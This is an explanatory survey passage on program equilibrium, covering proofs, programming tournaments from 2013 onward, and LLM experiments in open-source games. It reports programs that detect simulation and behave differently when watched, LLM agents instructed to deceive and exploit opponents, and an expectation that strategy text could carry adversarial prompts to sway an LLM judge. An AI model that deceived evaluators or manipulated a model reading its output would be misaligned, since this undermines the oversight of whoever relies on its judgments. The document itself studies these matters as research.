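No simulationist programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. The proof assumes that the programs don't punish anyone by running forever. The proof assigns each program a round according to how deeply its simulations are nested. A program that simulates nothing is in round 1, one that simulates only round-1 programs is in round 2, and so on. The players may have different chances of being in each round. If a pirate deviates only from some round onward, another pirate can detect this only if its program is in a later round.

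1. Let t be the last round that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever it is in round t or later.
2. Defecting in return can't deter it, because pirate 1 would still average at least 3/4 × 14, or 10.5. The others have to hire lawyers.
3. Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 2 has to notice as well. Let s be the probability that it does. Pirate 1 gains 4 when it defects and pirate 2 misses it, and everyone loses 1 when both lawyers appear. Deterrence requires s to be at least 4 × 3/4 × (1 − s), so s must be at least 3/4.
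4. Pirate 2 therefore reaches round t + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
5. Now suppose pirate 2 defects whenever it is in round t + 1 or later. By the same argument, pirate 1 must reach round t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. But t was the last round it reached that often, which is a contradiction.

Each pirate has to look further ahead than the other, and neither can do so forever. Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs avoid this problem because they detect any change in the text, even one that would rarely affect what the program does. A simulation can miss such a change because it shows only what the program does with one particular list of random numbers.

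Cooper and colleagues suggest that players might be able to create a shared list themselves by each putting a random string of bits in their program. The programs would combine the strings and generate a list from the result. If the other players choose their strings at random, no player can bias the combination. But the programs would have to read each other's strings, so they would no longer rely on simulation alone. A finite string also produces only finitely many lists, so there is a last possible round, and a program that recognized that round could safely defect in it. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long strings, finding that round would take too much computation, but they haven't proved it.

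### What nobody has proved

The outcomes that simulationist programs can reach without shared randomness are only partly known. For two players, the impossibility argument doesn't rule out any outcome that gives both more than their minimax value and is efficient in a slightly strengthened sense. It is an open question whether programs exist that achieve all these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues sketch a candidate that takes many samples of the earlier rounds and lets each player have different chances of being in each round. They conjecture which equilibria it can support.

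One of their examples shows why the chances may have to differ in complicated ways. A government chooses between democracy and dictatorship, and 99 citizens choose whether to pay their taxes. To deter citizens from evading taxes only in very late rounds, the government must be more likely than they are to reach those rounds. To deter the government from turning to dictatorship, some citizen must be more likely than the government to reach certain earlier rounds. These conditions can't both hold if every player's simulations stop with a constant probability at each step, as a πBot's do. The general argument doesn't rule out other patterns of stopping.

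Kovarik and colleagues write that they know of no full folk theorem for robust programs with more than two players. Cooper and colleagues' result appears to be one, provided the programs share randomness. Proof-based programs still have no published equivalent, but Oesterheld told Filan he was "pretty sure" that they could reach every outcome in the folk theorem if they had shared randomness, probably by combining proof search with ε-grounded simulation.

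## Programs written by contestants and by language models, 2013–2026

### Twenty-one programs in Scheme

The theorems describe what happens when players submit well-chosen programs. In 2013, Alex Mennen invited LessWrong's readers to submit any program and offered the winner half a bitcoin. Each entry was a function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. It received its opponent's source code and had 10 seconds to answer C (cooperate) or D (defect). Every program played every other program once, with Howard's payoffs: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its opponent. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if it had faced a defector, so stalling was never better than defecting.

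The tournament reported in Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) had 21 entries. Each would have scored 40 if all had cooperated and 20 if all had defected. The average was 29.4. Mennen reported that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and moved at random.

Luck had a lot to do with this. Three contestants submitted CooperateBot, and the identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader then ran the whole tournament another 100 times, which changed the order:

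| Entry | Official score | Average of 100 repeats | How it played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 35.0 | Defected at random 80% of the time |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.0 | Tossed a coin |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.5 | Tossed a coin |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 | Copied its opponent if the opponent passed a test |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.4 | Tried to cooperate only in simulations |
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 | Cooperated with CooperateBot and defected against the rest |
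| Three CooperateBots | 24–28 | 26.1 | Always cooperated |

Quinn's program, the best on average, exploited a popular test. A sample entry in Mennen's announcement ran its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperated if the opponent did. Tester uses the same test in Oesterheld's argument for cooperating with CooperateBot. Quinn's program passed the test and then defected, which earned 3 points from any entry that relied on the test. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would time out and get 0 instead of 1. The delay gained Quinn no points but lowered a rival's score in a contest where only the winner got a prize. In the theory, players care only about their own payoffs, so they have no reason to do this.

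### Mimics and word searches

Some entries decided whether to cooperate by checking the opponent's source code for certain words, although containing a word doesn't commit a program to anything. One cooperated with selbram's program because that program's text contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with DefectBot, because DefectBot's text did not contain "quine", "eval" or "thread". Oesterheld told Filan that a number of the entries made simple checks of this kind, and that the results were a little nonsensical.

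Other contestants came up with simulation on their own. They discussed a "MimicBot", essentially the ε-grounded FairBot, five years before Oesterheld published it. One contestant planned but never finished a program that would cooperate if it had at least a 1/2 chance of influencing its opponent's move. It would therefore have cooperated with a MimicBot whose chance of cooperating outright was at most 1/2, which is also the limit on ε with these payoffs.

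Selbram entered a mimic with a 1-in-100 random draw and a check that the opponent could reproduce its own code properly. The check was meant to make the mimic defect against programs that didn't meaningfully simulate their opponents. Selbram expected many other mimics and a lot of mutual cooperation, but the program defected in every match of the official run. It came second in the repeats by playing like DefectBot. All but two of the programs that cooperated with it would also have cooperated with DefectBot.

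BloodyShrimp's program exploited a flaw in how other mimics copied themselves. A mimic has to give its simulated opponent a program to play against, and several contestants were likely to use a slightly altered copy of their own program, which would then reproduce itself without further changes. If copying changed the size of the opponent's text, the opponent was probably the original and the match real, so BloodyShrimp's program defected. If the size stayed the same, BloodyShrimp's program was probably being simulated, so it cooperated. The equilibrium proof for the ε-grounded FairBot rules out this exploit by assuming that a simulated opponent receives exactly the input it would get in the real match.

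The random programs did well because of their scores against the other entries, not against the mimics. Against a MimicBot with a very small chance of cooperating outright, a program that defects 80 percent of the time averages about 1.2 points, while a cooperator gets 2. But only a few entries punished defection reliably. A program that ran a random opponent once might see it cooperate and so cooperate in return, only for the opponent to defect in the actual game.

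Bugs also hampered some entries. A contestant named nshepperd wrote a variation on PrudentBot that used simulation instead of proof, but it crashed whenever it ran a program that ran other programs. Another entry was supposed to run its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, defect if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise act as a mimic. Its author had to remove much of the code at the last minute, and it finished second from last.

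None of the contestants who explained their programs had used a proof search. In *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a programmer says they prefer simulation because they lack the skills to prove how an arbitrary program behaves. One reader of Mennen's results suggested that contestants instead submit each program with claims about itself and proofs that the tournament's software could check. A program could then claim that it cooperates with any program that makes the same claim. But the reader noted that this works only if everyone words the claim identically, because no program can recognize every equivalent wording. Contestants would have to agree on the text beforehand, as they would with copy-checking programs.

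### Looking ahead to the last round

A second tournament in 2014 replaced the single round with matches of 100 rounds. Programs could run each other but could not read each other's code. The tournament drew 11 entries, written in Haskell, and the organizer ran 1,000 elimination contests between them. In 963 of these, the same three programs tied in the final after cooperating with each other in every round. All three simulated later rounds to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection. They cooperated if it would and defected otherwise. DefectBot never survived the first stage.

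Much of this cooperation didn't need simulation. A contestant who shared first place thought that tit for tat would have done about as well, and a program close to tit for tat had the second-highest average score. Simulation mattered mainly near the end, when cooperation normally starts to break down in a game of known length.

One contestant described a simple program that prevents this. It defects forever once either player has defected, and in round 98 it also simulates the opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100 and defects immediately if either is a defection. In this tournament, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points per round, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector got 5. An opponent that defects only in round 100 would otherwise gain 2 points by doing so. Against this program, it gets 0 in round 98 and at most 1 in each of the last two rounds, for a total of at most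 2 points, compared with 9 for cooperating in all three. Two copies of the program halt without a random draw, because each simulates only rounds in which the other runs no simulations.

### Two hundred and forty characters

The later tournament *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* combined both designs. It ran on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on the winner. Each program received its opponent's source code and identification number, as well as the history of the match. Programs were written in JavaScript and had one second to answer. Matches lasted between 1 and 100 rounds and used Howard's payoffs. The organizer, Isaac King, disqualified any program that crashed.

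Contestants submitted 62 programs, and 42 were still in the tournament when it finished. Eight of the others had syntax errors. With scores averaged per round, universal cooperation would have given each program 84 points and universal defection 42. The average score was 59.5. CooperateBot came last with 42.3, DefectBot got 57.0 and tit for tat got 66.2. These scores imply that the field cooperated with CooperateBot about half the time and with DefectBot about 18 percent of the time.

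The winner, a simulator by a contestant called Multicore, scored 85.5. It simulated the opponent's next three moves, supposing that Multicore's program defected twice. If the opponent would cooperate and then defect twice in response, the program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, it simulated the opponent playing against tit for tat instead of against its own code.

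King had supplied a function for running other programs, but programs could detect when it was running them. One entry shut down the whole tournament whenever it detected that it was being simulated, which disqualified the program that had simulated it. Multicore fit a replacement function into the 240 characters so that simulated opponents couldn't detect the simulation, a condition that Kovarik and colleagues assume.

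Most contestants had neither the space nor the time for this. Filan, who came third, recalls that many programs cooperated if the opponent's code contained text that on its own would mean "cooperate". One public entry cooperated with any program containing "r = 1", although a defector could include those characters in a comment. Filan thinks such tricks were still better than nothing under these limits. The programs in second and third place apparently had fixed responses to particular opponents, which is useful when most entries are public.

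Each person could submit three programs, and one contestant, roma, reasoned that the betting made it more profitable to pick a strong program, submit others that helped it, and bet on it than simply to play well. All three of roma's programs cooperated only with selected opponents, including Multicore's, though Multicore had not arranged this. Filan realized afterwards that he should have done something similar. The extra points widened the gaps at the top, but Multicore calculated that the first five places would have been the same without them.

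The rules of a sequel on Manifold addressed some of these problems. Contestants submitted one program in each of three rounds, could study the earlier programs between rounds, and agreed not to collude. A crash no longer meant disqualification. But the new simulation function was so slow that, according to Multicore, it often ran out of time even on simple opponents.

### Can language models read a program?

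Language models can write a program much faster than a contestant, and they can read one without running it or proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models read programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked twelve models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot. To keep the models from relying on names such as "TitForTat", they removed the comments and, in the hardest version, replaced every name in the code with a random string.

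| Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning | After reasoning, with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| o4-mini | – | 87.6% | 84.2% |

The models did best when they reasoned before answering, and they had more trouble with strategies that use random numbers. The strategies are well known, so a model may have seen discussions of them in training even if it could not see their names. Newer models would probably score higher.

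The test is also easier than the problem a player faces in a program game. CooperateBot's moves are fixed, so the model only has to trace one program. To predict whether an opponent will cooperate with it, a player has to analyze a program that is reading the player's own. Löb's theorem and the ε-grounded FairBot were meant to handle this circularity.

Suppose the payoffs are again 3, 0, 4 and 1, and Column's program cooperates when a model predicts that Row's will and defects otherwise. If the model is right with probability a, Row averages 3a by cooperating and 4 − 3a by defecting, so Row does better by cooperating if a is above 2/3. At 88 percent accuracy, Row would average 2.64 by cooperating and 1.36 by defecting.

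That calculation treats the model's errors as random. A player with access to the same model could write a hundred defecting programs, find one that the model mistakes for a cooperator, and submit it for a payoff of 4. FairBot's only mistakes are defections, because it defects when it can't find a proof that its opponent cooperates, so an opponent gains nothing by searching for a program that confuses it.

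### Models that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2 play against each other. Each agent described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents could then read each other's last program and write new ones, for ten generations in all. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection earned each 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. In the second game, the Coin Game, players collect colored coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for a coin of its own color and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

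Some agents were told only to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. All three kinds generally did best against the cooperative agents, who lost some points to the other two kinds, but not many. The deceptive agents didn't score much better than their opponents. According to GPT-4o's classifications of the programs, the deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. GPT-4o also read the agents' descriptions of their own strategies, so its classifications may reflect their intentions as much as their code.

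The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first generation and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat that responded to earlier moves. The agents still used what they read of each other's code when they wrote new programs between matches, since GPT-4o found no link to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9 percent of cases.

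The experiment is a weak test of program equilibrium because, over ten rounds, a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading the opponent's code. In a single round, it would have to read or simulate the opponent to cooperate safely. Of the programs Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe, the closest to the theory's simulators came from a deceptive agent in the Coin Game. This program simulated how an assumed greedy opponent would reply to each possible move, rather than simulating the code it had been given, and chose the move with the best result.

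To see which instructions would win out over time, the researchers used a standard model from evolutionary game theory. If xᵢ is the share of agents with instructions i, and A is the table of average payoffs between the three kinds, the share changes at the rate

xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx).

The first term in the brackets is the average payoff of kind i and the second is the average for the whole population, so a kind spreads when its payoff is above average. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximizers took over from every starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

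Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The term is generous, because a program equilibrium has to withstand every program a player could submit, and each population here only had to withstand agents with two other sets of instructions. The result does fit the theory in that good and bad outcomes can both be stable.

### Best replies written as code

The same month, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposed using language models to improve such programs systematically. Oesterheld and colleagues had used a similarity score to avoid feeding one neural network into another. Lin and colleagues instead have the players use readable programs written by a language model.

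Their method, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, holds the opponents' programs fixed while the model works on one player's. The model reads the opponents' code and writes a program in response. The researchers run this program in the game and test whether its code works. They give the model the score and any errors as written feedback, and it revises the program. The process repeats as the players adapt to one another.

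Lin and colleagues report that this approach solves several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a grid world in which agents must coordinate their movements. Because the players in such games largely want the same thing, good results show that models can write programs that work together, but give little evidence of whether those programs would resist an opponent that profits from deceiving them.

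Lin and colleagues use FairBot and Löb's theorem to explain how programs that read each other can cooperate, but FairBot is not a player in their paper. They replace the proof search with a language model's judgment of what the code does, and give two reasons. The first, that no method can verify every program, is true, but FairBot doesn't need such a method. The second, that trivial changes to the text easily upset formal verification, applies to programs that check whether their opponent is a copy of themselves, not to FairBot.

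In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the method may also have the same bootstrapping problem as the neural networks with similarity scores, because most first attempts at a program may well ignore the opponent's code.

### Writing for the reader

The text of a strategy can manipulate a language model that interprets it. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, contestants publish their strategies, and language models read and apply them. One commenter expected the game to become a contest in writing adversarial prompts, won by whatever text led the model to favor its author, regardless of the opponent's strategy. The commenter suggested going back to programs that can examine or run one another. A program that runs its opponent's code receives only the resulting action, so a persuasive comment in the code has no effect on it.
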